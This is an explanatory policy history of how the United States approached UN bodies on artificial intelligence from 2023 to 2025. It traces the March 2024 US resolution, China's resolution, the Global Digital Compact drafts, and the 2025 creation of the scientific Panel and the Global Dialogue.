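# The United States and UN AI governance, 2023–2025

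## How does the UN take decisions on AI, and what did the United States first ask of it?

Between 2023 and 2025 the United Nations (UN), which has 193 member states, set up its first standing bodies on artificial intelligence (AI). Secretary-General António Guterres formed the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), whose experts served in a personal capacity, in October 2023. The General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. In September 2024 it adopted the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital policy. In August 2025 it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), a group of 40 experts who summarise research for governments, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly UN meeting of governments and other participants.

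The United States wrote the first of these texts under President Joe Biden. It came to reject global governance of AI under President Donald Trump, who returned to office in January 2025. How sharp a turn this was depends on what the United States had originally wanted from the UN, which was fairly little: shared principles, help for poorer countries, and no new institutions.

### Who speaks for the United States

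The US Mission to the United Nations in New York (the US mission), part of the State Department, negotiates texts and casts the American vote. Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield led it under Biden. In 2023 two other offices in the department handled AI diplomacy. *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, describes both. The Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy opened in April 2022, had about $24 million a year and 108 positions, and reported to the deputy secretary of state. Nathaniel Fick, a former Marine officer and software executive, led it as the first US ambassador-at-large for cyberspace and digital policy. The Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology opened in January 2023 to lead strategy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology.

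The division between the bureau and the envoy's office was unclear. Fick told senators that he oversaw both, while Love-Grayer said the envoy's office reported directly to the secretary of state. Bureau officials acknowledged to her agency that the two offices' work overlapped on issues involving both AI policy and internet governance.

The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which is separate from the department, advises the president on technology. The office does not negotiate in New York, but its director, Michael Kratsios, presented the US position on AI to the UN Security Council in September 2025.

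By then little of the State Department's arrangement remained. Fick left in January 2025. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation, and Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025) shows the cyber bureau under the department's economic growth office. CyberScoop reported that the plan moved the bureau's cybersecurity staff to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats under the arms control under secretary. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the plan omitted the technology envoy's office. On 11 July the department fired between nine and eleven people in the cyber bureau. It also fired all five civil servants in the envoy's office, according to people who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive, though some Foreign Service officers stayed on without knowing what would happen to them.

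A department spokesperson defended the changes, saying that many offices were duplicative or had outlived their purpose. The claim of duplication had some merit, since the bureau's own officials had described overlap. Still, the firings came only a month before the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue. The bureau did keep its division for internet governance, technical standards and the digital economy, which was probably the part closest to the UN's work on AI.

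The cyber ambassador's post was empty for a year and a half until the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady, a telecommunications official, on 7 August 2026, in a 51–47 vote on a package of more than 70 nominees. In *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, Matishak (2026) thought it unclear how much influence the job still had. The Bureau of Emerging Threats formally opened nearly a year after Rubio announced it. According to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*, its task is to counter adversaries who use advanced technology, including AI, as a weapon.

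### What the General Assembly can decide

Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Assembly can only make recommendations to states about their own conduct. It cannot oblige a government to pass an AI law or open a laboratory to inspectors. The Security Council can make decisions that every member must carry out. Axios' *Scoop* drew this contrast in reporting on the US resolution.

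The Assembly's binding powers concern the UN itself. It sets the budget, divides the cost among the members and creates new UN bodies. According to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), the session that adopted the first AI resolution opened with news that Liberia had paid enough of its arrears to fall below the Charter's limit. A state that owes two full years of dues can lose its vote, but no state can lose its vote for ignoring the AI resolution. Governments argue so hard over new UN bodies because the Assembly can create a panel that will publish findings even if a particular government objects, although no state is bound to follow those findings.

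A draft resolution starts with one state or a group of states. Others may co-sponsor it up to and including the day of the meeting, which signals support but creates no legal duty. When negotiators think they are nearly done, they can use a silence procedure, in which they circulate the draft with a deadline and it counts as agreed unless a state objects in time. An objection "breaks silence" and usually reopens the talks.

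At the formal meeting, the Assembly's president asks whether the Assembly agrees to adopt the draft. If no state has asked for a vote, the Assembly adopts it by consensus. Consensus does not require every state to support the draft, since a government may stay quiet for many reasons, including knowing that it would lose a vote. Any state can insist on a recorded vote, which lists how each delegation voted or whether it abstained. Most resolutions then need a simple majority of the yes and no votes, and no state has a veto.

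A government that dislikes part of a text but does not want to force a vote has two milder options. It can give an explanation of position, which states how it understands the text. Or it can issue a disassociation, which declares that it does not support the text, or named parts of it, though it did not block adoption. Neither statement changes the resolution's wording, but the government can cite either one when others later claim that it agreed.

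### What Washington asked for in 2023

The US government set out what it wanted from the Compact in its *Contribution of the United States of America for the Global Digital Compact*. The document is undated but most likely comes from spring or early summer 2023. It cites the agreed conclusions of the 67th session of the UN's Commission on the Status of Women, which ended in March 2023, and places the Compact consultations in their early stages. It does not mention the safety commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, which US officials brought up constantly afterwards.

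The United States asked for an "appropriately scoped" Compact, which in practice meant leaving out subjects that other forums already handled. It wanted to exclude cybercrime and state conduct in cyberspace, which the UN was negotiating separately. It wanted follow-up to run mainly through the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN gathering, and to align with the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on digital development that was then two decades old. It also said that some of the Secretary-General's earlier digital proposals, which it did not name, were problematic or unlikely to win agreement from all member states.

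The United States also insisted on a multistakeholder process, in which companies, researchers and civil society would take part alongside governments throughout the negotiations, not just in the opening consultations. It argued that principles can only be shared if everyone affected helps to write them. This arrangement also suits the United States because it has so many of the leading technology companies, and it dilutes the influence of governments that would prefer to settle digital policy among themselves.

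One of the nine sections that the US government proposed was on AI. It listed risks to jobs, human rights, privacy and national security, and recommended the approach of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the framework, a system's risk depends on the context in which people design, deploy and use it, so a model needs less scrutiny when it drafts advertisements than when it ranks patients for treatment. This approach needs no international regulator, because whoever builds or uses the system judges the risk, under whatever rules their country has. The US government accordingly asked that the Compact respect "a range of national and international approaches to governance".

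Fick explained the reasoning on 15 November 2023, in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published as *U.S. Leadership on Artificial Intelligence in an Era of Strategic Competition* (2024). Senator Todd Young asked whether the department meant to work through existing institutions or convene something new. Fick said the United States could form a new club of "techno democracies" or use its existing alliances and partnerships, and that he and Secretary of State Antony Blinken preferred the second. He did not want new secretariats with overhead, or "new sets of meetings for people to attend". He was talking about clubs of allies, so the remark is not direct evidence of his view of a UN body, but it matches the warnings against duplication in the submission on the Compact.

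In his prepared testimony, *Statement for the Record*, Fick (2023) named the UN as one venue among several, after the G7 and G20 groups of large economies and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries. He stressed the achievement of a G7 code of conduct for AI developers, which drew heavily on the commitments AI companies had made to the White House.

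Senators of both parties doubted that voluntary rules would restrain China or Russia. Fick agreed that they would not, but defended them on other grounds. He said voluntary commitments came quickly, did not slow American companies, and were a first step that regulation could follow. Norms that most countries accepted would also make violators stand out and give the United States "the legitimacy and the moral authority to call them out". This reasoning explains why an administration that did not want a UN regulator would spend months on a UN resolution, because a violator looks more isolated when more countries have agreed to the norms.

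Competition with China was another reason. In written answers to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the department said that China attracted other governments by promising them access to AI for development, and that this worked even when the details were vague. Blinken had already announced at a UN event that September that the department would work with Congress to provide $15 million for AI projects serving the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals for 2030 that UN members agreed in 2015.

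### The US resolution of March 2024

Within weeks of the hearing, the US mission was negotiating a General Assembly resolution built around those goals. In a White House statement on the day of adoption, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the talks had taken nearly four months. He said the United States had gone to the Assembly to have a "truly global conversation". Earlier AI initiatives had mostly come from groups of rich or powerful states. Seth Center, the deputy technology envoy, had made a similar case in February, in Nextgov's *US has shared AI security interests with ‘every country around the world’*. He wanted China in the discussion of risk, but still expected countries to end up with different laws.

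The US mission wrote the draft and then took comments from more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS. Axios reported that developing countries won additions on threats to jobs and on the electricity and broadband people need to benefit from AI.

More than half of the resolution's sponsors joined after the draft was printed. The draft of 11 March, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), listed 55 states. Three days later, the United States and 54 partners urged others to sign in the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), released by the European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS. China was on neither list. Thomas-Greenfield had been working for its support since December, and on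 21 March a UN official read China's name aloud among 71 late sponsors. Three of the 71 were already on the printed draft, so the resolution had 123 sponsors in all, and Russia was not one of them.

The president then asked the usual question, no state requested a vote, and the Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 78/265 (the US resolution). Thomas-Greenfield said afterwards that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", but adoption without a vote does not show that every member supported the text. Russia, for example, may have stayed silent because it was indifferent or because it expected to lose a vote.

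States can attach their own readings to an agreed text, as the United States did at the meeting. Developing countries have long sought technology transfer, and the resolution supports it "on mutually agreed terms". While introducing the draft, Thomas-Greenfield said for the record that her government took this to mean a voluntary basis. Mexico also wanted to explain its position, but the president ruled that its request had come after the item closed. Mexico's delegate disputed this, and the UN General Assembly record includes the dispute but not what Mexico meant to say about AI.

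In the resolution's thirteen numbered paragraphs, the Assembly calls upon states to give developing countries help ("capacity-building" in UN documents) with skills, computing power, data and funding. It encourages governments to write their own AI rules, and it encourages testing for risks before release, channels for outsiders to report flaws and incidents, and labels on AI-generated content where feasible. In the firmest passage, it calls upon states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, though each government decides for itself which systems those are. The resolution does not cover military AI. The United States was gathering signatures on a separate political declaration on that subject. It had drafted the declaration alone, and 54 countries had backed it by October 2024.

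The resolution has little legal substance, although Vice President Kamala Harris called it a step toward "clear international norms". UPI (2024) reported that it has no means of enforcement, and *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published for the American Society of International Law, finds that it contains no rules, no process for drafting a treaty and no proposal for any form of international AI governance. The resolution also does not set up a fund or a secretariat, or require states to report on what they have done.

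In the resolution, the Assembly asks existing UN agencies to do more on AI "within their respective mandates and resources", wording that rules out new money and new powers. The United States did accept one sentence more favourable to a UN role, in which the Assembly acknowledges that the UN "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe AI. The Assembly also looked forward to the Advisory Body's final report and to the Compact, and so left open whether the UN should have AI institutions of its own.

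## How did the United States respond to the Advisory Body, China's resolution and the Global Digital Compact in 2024?

In April 2024 the United States told other governments that any new UN body on AI was premature, but in September it joined a consensus that committed governments to creating two. The proposed bodies had become weaker in the meantime, which only partly explains why the United States changed its position.

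### What the Advisory Body proposed

The Advisory Body had about 38 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), argued that AI had a "global governance deficit". A few companies in a handful of countries were developing the technology and collecting most of the rewards, while its effects crossed borders. The report listed seven functions that an institution, or a network of them, would have to perform, but did not yet propose any institution. It estimated that regular scientific assessment could begin within six to twelve months, and that monitoring and enforcement would take about three years. It did not rule out binding global rules.

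On 25 March 2024, four days after the General Assembly adopted the US resolution, the Advisory Body briefed member states on the bodies it wanted. Lynch (2024) described the briefing in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, an article for Devex, a news site on international development. A scientific panel would report every six months and give early warning of risks. A high-level contact group would meet once a year to discuss governance, and a technical forum outside the UN would harmonise standards. A public-private partnership would share skills and technology with developing countries. The Advisory Body also wanted a global fund with $10 billion to start, and a "small, agile" AI office in the UN Secretariat.

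The Advisory Body left out the most ambitious idea then in circulation, an agency to monitor and verify how countries use AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Guterres had floated the idea in the summer of 2023, but the Advisory Body conceded that it was too early. The United States was therefore objecting to bodies that would study, discuss and fund but could not give governments orders.

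In its final report, also called *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the Advisory Body kept all six proposals in some form. The panel would now publish a main report each year and quarterly digests on uses of AI for the SDGs. The contact group became a twice-yearly policy dialogue. The standards forum became an "exchange", with the UN as a possible clearing house, and the partnership became a network of training centres. The Advisory Body still recommended a fund but no longer named a sum. The one new proposal was a framework for governing the data that developers use to train AI.

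### The American objections

Lynch reported in Devex on 25 April that the United States had circulated a confidential paper to foreign governments at the UN. According to his report, US officials wrote in the paper that it was "premature" to propose any new panels, funds, partnerships or other arrangements.

The officials reasoned that governments should first agree on what existing UN agencies could not do, and only then consider new ones. They added that nobody should read the US resolution as having identified such gaps.

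In its interim report, the Advisory Body wrote that no institution had the standing to make independent, worldwide assessments of where AI was heading. For its final report, it also counted which countries belonged to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the declarations from the AI safety summits. The United States and six other countries belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. The first figure means little, because one of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 members could belong to them all. The second figure is a good reason to discuss AI at the UN, but it does not show that the UN needs new bodies, since those 118 countries can already speak in its existing agencies.

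The paper also named agencies that could do the work. Lynch quoted its suggestions that the Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI and food security, and that the World Meteorological Organization could consider weather forecasting. Other agencies were already helping countries build AI skills. Some agencies agreed with the Americans. Diplomats told Lynch that the International Telecommunication Union, which hosts a yearly AI forum, and UNESCO, which had written ethical guidelines for AI, thought the plans duplicated their own work. Both agencies were in a dispute over responsibilities with Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, so each side had an interest in the outcome.

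The Advisory Body replied in its final report that many UN agencies touched on AI but none covered it comprehensively. This seems right for general-purpose systems. An agriculture agency can judge a tool that predicts harvests, but no agency is the obvious one to judge a model that writes software, tutors children and answers medical questions. The argument is stronger for a shared scientific panel than for another forum for debate. The United States and other delegations could point out that governments already discussed digital policy with companies and researchers at the Internet Governance Forum and the World Summit on the Information Society.

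US officials also wrote that the scientific panel might struggle to reach consensus on technical questions, which could make it "potentially counterproductive". The Advisory Body's main precedent was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. The comparison is imperfect because AI systems change within months and companies hold much of the evidence about them. The Advisory Body had recognised part of this problem and suggested arrangements with companies for access to information. Its final report also gave the panel the more realistic task of identifying where scientists agreed and where they needed to do more research, which it could do without settling every dispute.

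Finally, the United States did not want the UN at the centre of international work on AI. In the US resolution, the General Assembly had acknowledged the UN's unique contribution to reaching global consensus on AI, but according to Devex, US officials now wrote that this did not put the UN system "at the center of multilateral AI work". The Advisory Body wanted a network "with the UN at the heart of it", arguing that no other organisation had the same membership or legitimacy. But it had also written in its interim report that the UN should not try to be the sole arbiter of AI governance, so the two positions were closer than their wording suggested.

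China probably made the question of whether the UN should be at the centre of AI governance more sensitive. When talks on the Compact opened in early April, a Chinese diplomat said that the UN should be the "main channel" for AI governance and that member states should drive the process. The United States wanted companies and researchers to take part, and it had more influence in the G7 and the OECD, to which China does not belong.

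The United States took a milder tone in public. Ambassador Chris Lu, who oversaw the US negotiations on the Compact, told Devex that his government supported the Compact's goals and was "actively reviewing" its proposals on AI to avoid duplication.

### China's resolution

China introduced its own resolution, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311. In it, the Assembly asks states to help developing countries with training, technical assistance, joint research and technology transfer on mutually agreed terms. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI.

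Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a scholar of internet policy, compared the two resolutions in *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024), a bulletin from DENIC, the registry for Germany's internet domain. He found them similar because both were meant mainly for poorer countries and aimed to prevent an "AI divide". Neither resolution created a new body. The US one also covers testing before release, the reporting of flaws and the domestic rules governments should write, while China's is almost entirely about capacity-building.

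The United States co-sponsored China's AI resolution, and China co-sponsored the US one. The White House confirmed this in November 2024 after Biden met President Xi Jinping. Nate Evans, the US mission's spokesperson, said that China's text furthered the approach of the US resolution and that American diplomats had worked to strengthen it on human rights and trustworthy AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, called the two resolutions complementary.

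American export controls, however, limited access to advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department had restricted sales to China since October 2022, citing the chips' military uses. In October 2023 it tightened the rules and required licences for sales to more than 40 other countries, partly to stop China from obtaining chips through them. The controls did not legally conflict with the resolution, which is not binding and leaves technology transfer to mutual agreement. But computing power is one of the things developing countries most lack, and the United States kept control over who could buy the most advanced chips. China could also cite the resolution's wording on a non-discriminatory business environment against the controls. On the day the Assembly adopted the resolution, Fu criticised a planned US rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

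Co-sponsoring China's resolution therefore did not commit the United States to any particular transfer, and it avoided a public quarrel with developing countries over help they wanted.

### How the Compact's AI provisions changed

The Compact was harder for the United States because its drafts provided for new institutions from the start. The ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia led the talks. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) began as a "zero draft" dated 1 April, more than three weeks before Lynch reported on the US paper. A first revision followed in May, a second on 26 June, and a third, *GDC Rev 3 silence procedure* (2024), on 11 July.

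| Draft | UN's role in AI governance | Scientific panel | Meeting on governance | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | "central" | Reports every six months, with early warning if needed | Yearly dialogue of experts, including government AI safety institutes | $100 million fund, from voluntary contributions |
| First revision, May | "vital" | Reports, at no fixed interval | Yearly contact group of government experts | $100 million fund |
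| Second revision, 26 June | "critical" | Yearly reports | Yearly dialogue of member states | Fund, no sum |
| Third revision, 11 July | "important" | No set reports | Dialogue of governments and others, no interval | Secretary-General to suggest financing options |
| Adopted text, 22 September | "important" | No set reports | Dialogue of governments and others, no interval | Secretary-General to suggest voluntary financing options |

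Several changes match the objections in the US paper. The UN's role went from "central" to "important". In the first revision, states would have promised to promote scientific "consensus" on AI, which US officials thought the panel might not reach, but from the second revision onwards this became scientific "understanding". Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available*, an analysis from a site that follows digital diplomacy, shows that the June text also dropped the panel's role in developing common definitions, assessment methods and ways to reduce risks. In July, a reference to sharing good practice replaced one to interoperable safety standards.

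The United States may not have been responsible for all of these changes. The drafts do not show who asked for each one, and other Western governments also worried about duplication.

On 12 July the two ambassadors put the third revision under a silence procedure. More than ten states and groups objected, including the European Union, Russia and the G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries. The United States also objected, according to DENIC and *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024), a blog on the negotiations. DENIC reported that Western governments criticised the chapters on AI, data governance and follow-up because they saw too many new institutions and processes in them, and that these governments wanted more support for the Internet Governance Forum. Surasky wrote that talks reopened on all the paragraphs about the panel and the dialogue. Neither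 account separates the American objections from those of other Western states.

A fourth revision, circulated on 28 August, also failed. According to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024), the objections this time came from Russia and members of the G77, including India and Iran, and were mostly to the language on human rights and internet shutdowns. DENIC does not mention the United States, which suggests that Washington could accept the text by then.

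World leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on subjects from peacekeeping to development finance. Russia tried to amend the Pact at the last minute to say that the UN must not intervene in states' domestic affairs. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) reports that the Republic of the Congo's motion to take no action on the amendment passed by 143 votes to 7. China abstained. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus, although Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from the Compact, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

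In the adopted Compact, states commit to establishing the Panel within the United Nations and to starting the Dialogue on the margins of existing UN meetings. The Panel is to assess the effects, risks and opportunities of AI, drawing on existing research networks. The Compact leaves governments to negotiate later who will sit on the Panel, who will pay for it and how often the Dialogue will meet. That negotiation ended in August 2025.

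Developing countries did not get the fund the Advisory Body had recommended, only a request that the Secretary-General work out "innovative voluntary financing options" and take that recommendation into account.

### What Lu put on record

On 7 October, governments gave their explanations of position. According to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *18th plenary meeting* (2024), Lu said that the United States was "proud to have supported" the Compact. But he also said that the Pact and its annexes created no new rights or obligations under international law, and that technology transfer meant voluntary transfer on mutually agreed terms.

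On AI, he briefly warned against duplication and said that nothing in the Compact required a new UN office for AI, an idea the United States did not support. He was right about the text. In the Compact, member states asked the Secretary-General to propose an office that would build on the existing envoy's office and coordinate the UN's work on digital technology in general, whereas the Advisory Body had wanted one specifically for AI.

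Lu did not name or criticise the Panel or the Dialogue. He said the United States had submitted a detailed list of clarifications in writing, and he read out only a few, so the speech is not a complete account of American reservations. Still, it was an explanation of position and not a disassociation.

The European Union and Britain were also cautious at the same meeting. The EU warned against duplicating work done elsewhere and called a global AI fund "only one potential option". Britain wanted the UN's efforts to complement wider international work. Fu, by contrast, spoke of the UN's "leading role" and of universally recognised rules.

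### Why Washington accepted the two bodies

Lu gave only one reason for joining despite the differences, "the spirit of solidarity", and he was speaking of the whole Pact. He also praised the Pact's support for human rights, gender equality and multistakeholder participation.

One likely reason the United States did not block the Compact is that it had gains to protect. CEPA describes the Compact's grounding in human rights law as a victory for Western countries over Russia and China, which had wanted more state control of the internet. If the United States had contested the AI paragraphs, the human rights passages could have been reopened too. This does not explain why it accepted the AI commitments without dissociating itself from them, since Russia and Argentina had shown that a state could do that without stopping adoption.

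The weakening of the two bodies helps to explain the rest of the US response. By September, the Panel had lost its fixed reports and its early-warning role, the Dialogue could not make decisions, and neither had a budget. The United States would also have a say in the rules for both. Accepting them was a much smaller concession than accepting the six bodies in the March briefing would have been.

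The July objection complicates this account, because the AI provisions that the United States accepted in September were almost the same as those in the draft it had rejected. The main differences were the word "voluntary" in the passage on money, the reference to the Advisory Body's fund, and the loss of a line saying that the Panel's work could inform the Dialogue. Washington's main complaints in July may have lain outside the AI chapter. It did better on the Internet Governance Forum. In 2023 it had asked to run much of the follow-up through the forum, and the adopted text singles the forum out as a means of carrying out the Compact. The United States may also have run out of time, because the leaders' summit could not be delayed.

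Relations with developing countries probably also mattered. The State Department had told senators that China was winning over other governments with promises of access to AI. The United States had co-sponsored China's resolution less than three months earlier. Staying out of two bodies in which every country would have a voice would have undone some of that effort. The United States also could not have won a vote alone.

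In April the United States had argued that governments should first establish whether existing agencies left any gaps. By joining the consensus on the Compact, it gave up its best chance to argue that the UN did not need the Panel and the Dialogue. The next round of talks was about how to set them up.

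## What did the United States accept and reject when the UN created its AI panel and dialogue in August 2025?

The United States let the General Assembly create the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote on 26 August 2025. It disassociated itself only from wording on gender and the Sustainable Development Goals, but it also told the Assembly that governments did not need to reach common positions through the Dialogue. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. According to the United Nations' timeline, *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025), the talks began on 17 January, three days before Trump's inauguration, so his administration represented the United States for almost all of them.

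### The rules of the two bodies

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (resolution 79/325, 2025) settled the details that the Compact had left open. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their independence.

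The limit of two members per nationality probably restricts the United States and China the most, since so many leading AI researchers come from those two countries. The members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Both joined Guterres on 1 July 2026 for the press conference that launched the Panel's preliminary report (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

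Each year the Panel must produce one summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, it could report how well current tests detect a dangerous capability, but it could not tell governments to require those tests. The Panel works from existing research and may add briefs on particular themes. Its co-chairs also update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. The Compact had not set a schedule for reports, so governments gave the Panel more reporting duties than they had promised in 2024.

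The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and civil society take part, and senior government figures have a separate segment. The resolution lists seven subjects, including safety, human rights, human oversight, open-source models and the gaps in skills and computing power between countries. For each meeting, the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

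Neither the panel nor the dialogue can write binding rules, inspect a laboratory, make a company hand over data, stop the release of a model or penalise a government, and neither has a fund to distribute. *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, calls them "mostly powerless" but expects them to help set the international agenda and perhaps produce non-binding norms.

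Both bodies must also exclude military AI from their work. That boundary will be hard to draw because an army and a hospital can use the same model to search for flaws in software. Chatham House noted that the exclusion leaves the treatment of such dual-use technology unclear. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the arrangements when it reviews the Compact during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

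Just before the Assembly adopted the resolution, a Secretariat official put the cost at $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026, according to the meeting transcript, the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025). The full cost would be higher, because these figures exclude travel, which the Secretariat expected donors to cover, and many of the meeting costs, which it could not estimate until it knew the meetings' timing, location and format. Even so, the estimates are far smaller than the $100 million fund in the first draft of the Compact.

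The resolution asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates" and encourages donations, which donors must make public. According to Chatham House, some experts feared that donations from technology firms would compromise the bodies' independence.

Existing agencies ended up doing much of the work. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) lists itself, UNESCO, the UN's digital office and the Secretary-General's office as the joint secretariat for the Dialogue. In April 2024 the United States had recommended relying on existing agencies, but it wanted them to do the work in place of new bodies, not to run new bodies.

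### The dispute over an outcome

The hardest question was whether the Dialogue should produce a text negotiated by governments. Such a text would not be binding, but governments could cite it against one another and build later agreements on it. If the Dialogue produces only a co-chairs' summary, no government has to agree to its contents.

Successive drafts of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025) contain different answers and different rules for choosing the Panel.

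| Text | What the Dialogue should lead to | Choosing the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Second revision, 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the review of the Compact | Secretary-General considers nominations from states and others |
| Third revision, 24 June | A separate General Assembly resolution before the review | Same, with at most two members of one nationality |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | A negotiated declaration, which companies and others could endorse | No mention of states' nominations; at most two members of one affiliation |
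| Adopted text, 26 August | Consultations "to agree on common understandings" | States' nominations return; both limits apply |

The G77 and China said they could not support the second revision, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a report by Global Partners Digital, a human rights group that followed the talks. They wanted governments to have the leading role and developing countries to get more help with their own AI policies. Iran later told the Assembly that the G77 and China had asked in a letter for the Dialogue to produce a negotiated outcome every two years and for states to have a central role in nominating the Panel.

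The third revision of the United Nations text appeared a week after that report. It provided for a full resolution on AI governance, probably as a concession to the G77 and China. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), an account from a civil society project on digital policy, calls the idea of a resolution contentious but does not name the states that opposed it.

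The fourth revision of the UN text replaced the resolution with a declaration, which governments would still have negotiated under the two diplomats leading the review of the Compact. Ambassadors Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated this draft on 17 July and put it under a silence procedure that ended at 1 p.m. the next day.

The United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (August 2025) includes a fifth revision of the text, in a file dated 1 August. At least one government had probably broken silence on the previous draft, because the ambassadors would otherwise have had little reason to reopen it.

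The final paragraph 8 drops the word "declaration" and replaces "negotiations" with "consultations". The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold these consultations, and the result will feed into the review of the Compact. The paragraph does not specify what form the common understandings should take, whether every state must agree to them, or what happens if the consultations fail. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, so this part of the compromise is still untested.

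The final text restored the reference to states' nominations for the Panel, which the fourth revision had dropped. This may have been a concession to the G77 and China in exchange for the weaker clause.

No published account identifies the governments that objected to the fourth revision or records what the United States asked for during the eight months of talks. Judging by its August statement, the United States probably opposed a negotiated declaration, but other participants had doubts too. The EU wanted the Dialogue to remain open to everyone involved in AI, and Global Partners Digital had urged governments to avoid "purely state negotiated outcomes".

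The evidence is thin partly because governments negotiated in private. Rahimi-Midani (2025) complained in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* that outsiders were invited only twice, for a couple of hours each time. The United States had asked for outsiders to take part throughout the negotiations on the Compact, but there is no public sign that it did so for the panel and dialogue.

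The United States did not sponsor the August 2025 resolution. The UN General Assembly catalogue shows that the Assembly's president submitted the draft. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* says the United States sponsored it with 123 co-sponsors, but this appears to confuse it with the US resolution of March 2024, which had 123 sponsors in all.

### What the American delegate said

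The United States could have asked for a vote on the AI resolution on 26 August. At the same meeting, it asked for one on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions. It was willing to stand alone, so it probably let the AI resolution pass because it found the text tolerable, or at least not worth contesting once it had put its objections on record.

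The UN's press summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, reports the American complaints about the other resolution but omits the remarks on AI. The transcript includes them in full, but speech-recognition software produced it, so individual words may be wrong. The official record, listed in the UN General Assembly catalogue as A/79/PV.89, is the authority on exact wording.

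The delegate began by thanking Costa Rica and Spain for "so ably steering this text to consensus", and called the United States the leader in AI and the world's "partner of choice". The delegate said that progress depended on human judgment, friendly cooperation, political freedom and national sovereignty, "not global governance nor technocratic control", and that the United States would reject attempts by global bodies to exert "undue influence" over AI governance. The word "undue" allows for some influence, and the delegate did not accuse the Panel or the Dialogue of exerting undue influence.

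The delegate also warned that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes censorship more likely. Resolution 79/325 does not regulate AI, so this makes more sense as a warning about what might follow than as a criticism of the resolution. Costa Rica's ambassador had just told the Assembly that the two bodies were the first pillars of "a new multilateral architecture", and had referred to the UN's "central role", a phrase that is not in the resolution. Still, any binding rules would need a separate treaty, which the United States could decline to join.

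The delegate said that the United States regarded the Panel as a "non-binding international independent scientific process". This is a fair description, since the Panel summarises research and cannot prescribe policy. The delegate did not criticise the Panel's size, its cost or how the UN would choose its members. Six months later, according to a UN press summary, the United States strongly objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and asked for a recorded vote.

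The United States objected to only one part of the new bodies' design, paragraph 8. Its delegate said it was not necessary "to agree to areas of common understanding based on intergovernmental consultation" and that doing so would be inconsistent with keeping the Dialogue open and frank.

This is partly right, since diplomats speak more carefully when they expect others to turn their words into an agreed text. But the consultations are separate, and the co-chairs of only one Dialogue have to hold them, so most of the discussion could go on as before. Developing countries left out of the smaller AI initiatives also had good reason to want a result.

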